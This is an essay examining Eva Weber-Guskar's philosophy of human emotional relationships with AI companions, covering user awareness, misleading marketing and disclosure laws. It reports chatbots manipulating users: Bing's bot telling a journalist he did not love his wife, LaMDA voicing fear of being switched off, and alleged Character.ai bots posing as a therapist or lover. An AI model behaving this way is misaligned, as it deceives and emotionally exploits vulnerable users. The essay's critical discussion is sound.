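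The third chapter of *Gefühle der Zukunft* has nearly the same title as the lecture. One part is about "a semblance of friendship and love", another is about new kinds of relationships, and the last is about the dangers of fiction and the challenge of new emotional repertoires, so the book and the lecture evidently share a theme. Weber-Guskar kept working on it in 2025. According to Ruhr University Bochum, she gave a talk in March called "Is it all just a game?", which contrasted fictitious emotional relationships with "alternative" ones, and another in July on "fictionalist and realist accounts". "Realist" seems a good word for the attitude she recommended in Passau, because a user with that attitude responds to what is actually there.

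In *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, their introduction to a journal issue, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar mention the question of whether simulated emotions amount to deception but do not answer it. They report findings that chatbots can worsen distortions of reality and psychoses, which is a more severe form of the danger Weber-Guskar described in Passau.

Her example of someone who gets it right is a pensioner who regularly discusses theological questions with an AI pastor. The University of Passau does not say why she thinks he succeeds, but it is probably because his interest is in theology. The program's objection to a reading of Job can be a good one whether or not anybody meant it. He is a rather easy case compared with Cheng and Lydia, who talk mostly about themselves, and much of what they enjoy is that someone seems to care. Even the pensioner could make the mistake of taking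 comfort in the AI pastor's promise to pray for him, when nobody was going to say the prayer.

It is also unclear whether the new emotionality would consist of familiar emotions directed only at fitting targets, as in the 2021 article, or of emotions we do not yet have names for. The first kind would be enough to answer the charge of deception.

### Emotions that the product invites

Even when people know which emotions are fitting, they may not be able to limit themselves to those. Weber-Guskar opens the book with two men who knew a good deal about the technology. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine read messages from the language model LaMDA about its "deep fear" of being switched off, and hired a lawyer for it. An early chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not really love his wife. Roose called the conversation one of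 the most bewildering experiences of his career. Lemoine believed that LaMDA was afraid and acted on that belief, but Roose was shaken even though he may not have believed that the chatbot had feelings.

Both saw only text. Weber-Guskar notes that since May 2024, GPT-4o users have been able to hear an expressive voice with a charming laugh, and that the system can detect signs of emotion in a user's face and respond to them. Each of these features makes it easier for users to react to a feeling the system doesn't have.

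There is a little evidence on the other side. Neuroscience News describes a study on why users feel affection for their AI friends but no guilt when they delete the chat history. If that is right, users can be fond of a chatbot without feeling all the other emotions, such as worry about what deletion does to it. However, the study explains this by comparing chatbots to fictional characters, so it supports the fiction account at least as much as the realist one. Users also delete a history on their own initiative, and they might find it harder if the program begged them not to.

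Weber-Guskar imagines that Karen has lived with her robot for years and, when a car is about to hit both the robot and a child, saves the robot instead of the child. She argues that nothing about the relationship justifies this, since the difference between a living being and a machine is as clear as before. But she grants that Karen's motivation to act in the robot's favor will probably change while she lives with it. If this can happen to someone who knows exactly what she bought, then knowing which emotions are fitting won't always prevent unfitting ones.

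Some of the temptation is avoidable, though. In a footnote to the 2022 chapter, Weber-Guskar says that a good relationship with a chatbot does not require the chatbot to simulate affection in return. On her account, Azuma's makers could replace "I missed you" with "Welcome back", and Cheng could still have every reaction in the upper half of the table.

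## When simulation misleads and what users must know

Azuma's makers may well keep the greeting "I missed you", since users like to hear it. Whether it misleads anyone then depends on the user, and Weber-Guskar chose examples of users who are hard to mislead. In the 2021 article, Karen, Cheng and Lydia are healthy, chose their systems freely and have human company as well, and no salesperson lied to them.

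Weber-Guskar builds these features into her examples to isolate one question, whether such a relationship is objectionable in itself. She never says that each feature is necessary. If one is missing, her argument does not cover the case, but that does not mean she would condemn it. Near the end of the article, she speaks favorably of one such case, suggesting that a relationship with a machine could be a form of therapy for people with severe trauma, for example from child abuse, because it might let them feel less alone without having to fear anyone. These people are not healthy in the sense she stipulated, and some of them may have no friends. She also thinks it is debatable whether everyone needs other people to flourish.

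Her only stated requirement is that users understand the technology. In her chapter on Replika in Loh and Loh's *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2023), she says that using the chatbot is good only for people who are "fully aware" of its capacities and limits.

### What users have to understand

According to the chapter, users should understand at least these points:

- Replika has no consciousness and no feelings. Nothing matters to it, and nothing a user does can benefit it.
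- Its advice is either generic or reflects what the user has already told it. It cannot draw on experiences of its own, as a friend can who has been through a divorce.
- It is not a moral agent and cannot take responsibility for what it says.
- Talking to it develops only one side of a person's character. Lydia may learn to speak more freely about herself, but she does not practice patience or compassion, and she never has to answer for something she did.

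Finally, a user can be wrong about her own life even if she knows exactly what the machine is. Weber-Guskar quotes the philosopher Alexis Elder, who warns that old people and their caretakers may mistake relief from loneliness for friendship, which is still missing. Someone can make this mistake without thinking that the robot likes her.

Weber-Guskar's point about advice is now dated. When she wrote, the company behind Replika said that about 30 percent of the chatbot's sentences were programmed and that it improvised the rest after learning from the user. Today's chatbots run on large language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so their advice may include what people learned from their own divorces. But a chatbot still hasn't been through a divorce, so it is still false when it says "I know how that feels."

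She also mentions that Replika often failed to understand more complex remarks and gave nonsensical replies. Each failure must have reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Better models fail this way less often, so users now have to rely more on themselves to remember it.

Taken literally, "fully aware" would exclude nearly everyone, including many engineers. It seems more sensible to require that users know whatever bears on their feelings and decisions. Cheng has to know that nobody is waiting for him at home, but not how a language model chooses the next word. Weber-Guskar describes these points as attitudes that users should cultivate, which suggests practice over time rather than reading a notice once. Her optimism also depends on appropriate design and on sufficient explanation and education, so others share the responsibility. In her book she says that surely not everyone who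 uses these systems is clear about what they are getting into. If she is right, many users do not meet her requirement.

### People outside the conditions

In the Replika chapter, Weber-Guskar sets aside people with dementia who use such a system at others' prompting and don't fully understand it. She excludes them because she wants to discuss voluntary relationships, and she draws no conclusion about care homes. But if Replika is good only for people who are fully aware of its limits, then it isn't good for someone who cannot understand them. That is hard to reconcile with her 2021 article, where she reports without objection that Paro improves patients' well-being. Perhaps users need to understand less about a robot seal that only squeaks and wags its tail than about a chatbot that talks about its feelings.

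Dementia also raises a problem because a user's understanding of a chatbot may not last. *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, presents the work of Julian De Freitas, who considers chatbots as daily companions for people losing their memory. He thinks they could offer patient conversation and track cognitive decline. A woman in the early stages might understand such a chatbot well and choose it freely, but a year later remember neither the choice nor the explanation. Weber-Guskar's argument would not then help her family decide whether she should keep using it. They would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether it calms her.

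Her examples do not include children either. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* describes a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.ai. Her 14-year-old son took his own life in February 2024 after developing an intense relationship with one of the company's chatbots. She accuses the company of programming its systems to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. If that is true, the company broke the condition about sellers, whatever the user's age. His age also raises doubts about how freely he chose and how much he understood. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) reports that Italy imposed sanctions on Replika in 2023 because of concerns about users under 18. In *KI-Chatbots* (November 2026), Nicolaus still asked whether people have enough protection against emotional dependence and manipulation, and considered young people especially at risk.

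Some adults understand the technology and still fall outside the conditions because the machine has crowded out other people. The Goethe-Institut mentions fathers who admit to neglecting their families for AI companions that make them feel more alive. In 2021, Weber-Guskar considered a similar worry, that affection for machines wastes time and feeling that people need. She replied that being fonder of a robot than of a neighbor's child may be deplorable but neglects no duty, because nobody has a right to be loved. This reply doesn't excuse the fathers, because they have duties to their own children that they don't have to a neighbor's child.

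### Advertisements that say the machine cares

In 2020 Replika's makers advertised it as "The AI companion that cares". In the Replika chapter, Weber-Guskar calls this problematic if "cares" is meant in the demanding sense that involves consciousness and emotions. She has fewer objections to the rest of the advertisement. She thinks it is safe to say that Replika listens in a basic way, and even safer to say that it gives users room to express themselves, since they have to put their thoughts into words to start a conversation.

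Someone who wants a companion will naturally take "cares" in the demanding sense, and the slogan would lose most of its appeal without that sense. The company could answer that it meant the word in a weaker sense, as a hand cream may care for the skin, but people who buy hand cream aren't looking for company. Monti and colleagues similarly ask what is misleading about encouraging people to expect a caring relationship with something that can't care.

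Laestadius and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, quote a longer description of Replika in which Luka, the company that makes it, promises "an actual emotional connection" with an AI so good that it "almost seems human". Weber-Guskar could accept both phrases, because on her account the user's attachment is real even though it is one-sided, and "almost seems human" describes only how Replika appears. A more serious problem is that the company recommends Replika to people who are "going through depression, anxiety, or a rough patch", whom Weber-Guskar excludes by stipulating that users are in good health.

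Tuschling and Weber-Guskar (2025) object to product advertising and some research papers that describe computers as empathic or as emotional companions. One of their examples is Nomi, an app whose makers offer a companion with memory and "a soul". The claim about memory is fair enough, since the app can store what a user tells it, but pairing the two makes a soul sound like just another feature. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar think the industry uses such language partly to keep people from rejecting the technology in their private lives.

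Weber-Guskar does not say how a false slogan affects the relationship that follows. On her conditions, the effect should depend on whether the buyer believes the slogan. If Lydia reads "cares" and doesn't believe it, she remains an informed user, although the company has still published a falsehood. If she does believe it, someone else has deluded her, and Weber-Guskar's defense no longer applies.

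### Being deceived and being at fault

A buyer who believes the slogan is mistaken, but may not be to blame. In *Über Künstliche Intelligenz philosophieren* ("Philosophizing about artificial intelligence", 2020), Weber-Guskar answered questions from school students who had watched the film *Ex Machina*. In the film, a programmer called Caleb comes to believe that Ava, a humanlike robot, longs for freedom. He helps her escape, with deadly results. The students asked whether he acts rightly or lets himself be deceived.

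Weber-Guskar replied that whether Caleb acts rightly and whether Ava deceives him are separate questions. If he is convinced that Ava has basic and legitimate wishes, and wants to help her as he would help anyone else with such wishes, he acts rightly. If she has deceived him, he is not at fault for how things turn out. Weber-Guskar thinks that expecting him to have been more careful demands a great deal of him, given how perfect Ava is. She adds that the film leaves open whether he is wrong about Ava's mind, because Ava's cruelty at the end proves that she is bad but doesn't prove that she lacks consciousness.

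This view is gentler than that of Sparrow, who thought owners of robot dogs might be foolish. On Weber-Guskar's distinctions, how foolish a user is depends partly on how good the imitation is. It seems to follow, though she does not say so, that as simulations improve, users deserve less of the blame for false beliefs and makers deserve more. By the same standard as Caleb, Blake Lemoine meant well when he tried to help LaMDA. It is harder to say he was careful enough, since he worked at the company that built it.

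In the same interview she said that she saw no reason to create AI that can feel, or even AI that looks as if it could. She argued that people already fail to give humans and animals the moral consideration they deserve, and that AI should help with humanity's problems rather than add to them. A year later she defended people who live with Pleo and Azuma. The two views are compatible because a product can be a bad idea even if its owner does nothing wrong, so her defense of users does not imply a defense of the companies that sell to them.

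### Bendel's warnings

Weber-Guskar reports Oliver Bendel's proposal that makers build distancing effects or outright warnings into robots meant for personal relationships. Under this proposal, the robots would remind users from time to time that they are only machines, and so are not suited to personal relationships and cannot share a life with anyone.

Weber-Guskar doesn't say that she opposes reminders, though a reader could easily conclude that she does because she links Bendel to the argument she rejects. She agrees with his warning that the robot is only a machine, but disagrees that this makes it unfit for a relationship. A robot that reminded users only that it is a machine would be telling them something she wants them to know. She doesn't say in the article or the Replika chapter whether reminders should be mandatory. In the introduction to her book, she calls for a public debate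 about how to design such systems and, where needed, regulate them.

Bendel's German word for distancing effects, *Verfremdungseffekte*, comes from the playwright Bertolt Brecht. Brecht had actors step out of their roles, for example, to keep the audience from becoming absorbed in the story, although the audience already knew they were in a theater. Such interruptions can therefore be useful to someone who has no false belief to correct. They would also address the worry Weber-Guskar expressed in Passau about people who make a chatbot their constant companion, though this is an inference from her worry and not her own proposal. They would have a drawback, because Cheng can hardly enjoy imagining that Azuma is glad to see him if she keeps telling him that she isn't.

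### "This is an AI" and "this does not feel"

The content of the reminder matters a great deal. The alleged deception is about whether the machine has feelings, and people can believe that it does without mistaking it for a human. Cheng chose a hologram, so he would learn nothing new from being told "this is an AI." Lemoine knew that LaMDA was an AI and still believed that it was afraid.

The main disclosure rules address the mistake of thinking a chatbot is human. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers since August 2, 2026 to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It probably is obvious to someone who has just downloaded an "AI companion". California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to state that the chatbot is artificially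 generated and not human if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and during long sessions it must repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break.

Neither rule requires a statement about feelings. Azuma could comply with both by announcing that she is an AI, and still say that she missed Cheng. In *The Illusion of Sentience*, Bohn argues that transparency rules are not enough, because people are wired to treat humanlike things as human, and that humanlike systems need limits. Weber-Guskar's article and chapter predate both laws, and we can't tell from them what she would think of either.

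### Whether knowing is enough

Telling users "this does not feel" may not work much better. Laestadius and colleagues analyzed 582 posts related to mental health from Replika's Reddit forum, written between 2017 and 2021. They found emotional dependence that resembled dependence on another person. Users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to attend to, so people who had come for support could end up looking after the chatbot.

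These users may have believed that Replika needed them, or they may have known it didn't and felt obliged anyway. Forum posts are poor evidence of which was true. If they already knew, telling them again would not have helped. The study also cannot show how common the problem is, because it covers only people who chose to write about their experiences. The forum had about 60,000 members in early 2023, according to *Chatbots as social companions*, while Replika had more than 10 million users in 2022.

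Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, once spent 30 minutes with a user who believed his Replika was suffering from emotional trauma. She told him that this doesn't happen to Replikas because each is "just an algorithm". *How belief in AI sentience is becoming a problem*, on the website Stare Into The Lights My Pretties, reports the story and notes that people may suspect a company of hiding something when it dismisses their belief. This is an anecdote, but the suspicion is understandable when the company has advertised a companion that cares. Users will probably find a disclosure more credible if the chatbot's next message doesn't contradict it.

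A good experiment on reminders would have to measure beliefs, feelings and decisions separately. After a month of reminders, Cheng might miss Azuma as much as before but no longer leave parties early for her sake. A questionnaire about attachment would show no effect, even though the reminders had done what Weber-Guskar's account requires. If he had never believed that Azuma was lonely, and the reminders only made him miserable, they would have harmed him without any benefit.

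### If it is uncertain whether machines feel

All this assumes that "this does not feel" is true, which Weber-Guskar takes for granted in both the article and the chapter. In a footnote to the chapter, she says this is her view of current technology, roughly following the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, and that followers of Dennett might disagree. She does not think it must always be true. In the 2020 interview, she said there is no a priori reason why only biological beings could be conscious.

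Tuschling and Weber-Guskar call most work on the possible feelings of AI systems highly speculative, but add that most researchers do not dare to rule out much for the future. According to heise online's *Missing Link*, an interview with the computer scientist Karsten Wendland, the AI company Anthropic already employs a researcher who examines AI systems for signs of consciousness and aims to monitor their well-being. A company that funds such research can hardly assure its users that its systems are not conscious.

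An honest disclosure could then say that the program writes "I missed you" because its training and its makers' instructions lead it to write such things, that there is no good evidence that it feels anything, and that its own statements about its feelings do not count as evidence. Someone who shares Weber-Guskar's view can accept all of this, and so can someone who thinks it is an open question whether the program feels anything. The makers could also tell Cheng what the system was doing during the four days he was with his parents. If it was not running, it was not longing for him during that time, even if machines can be conscious.

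Makers could also exploit uncertainty about whether Azuma has any experiences. Telling Cheng that "scientists cannot rule out that she loves you" might be true, but it would be badly misleading, because that uncertainty is no reason to think that she loves him. If the makers came to think that Azuma might really miss Cheng, they would have to ask whether they may sell her at all before deciding what to tell customers. Weber-Guskar said in the interview that any being capable of pain deserves moral consideration, and that trying to build one would be dangerous and senseless.
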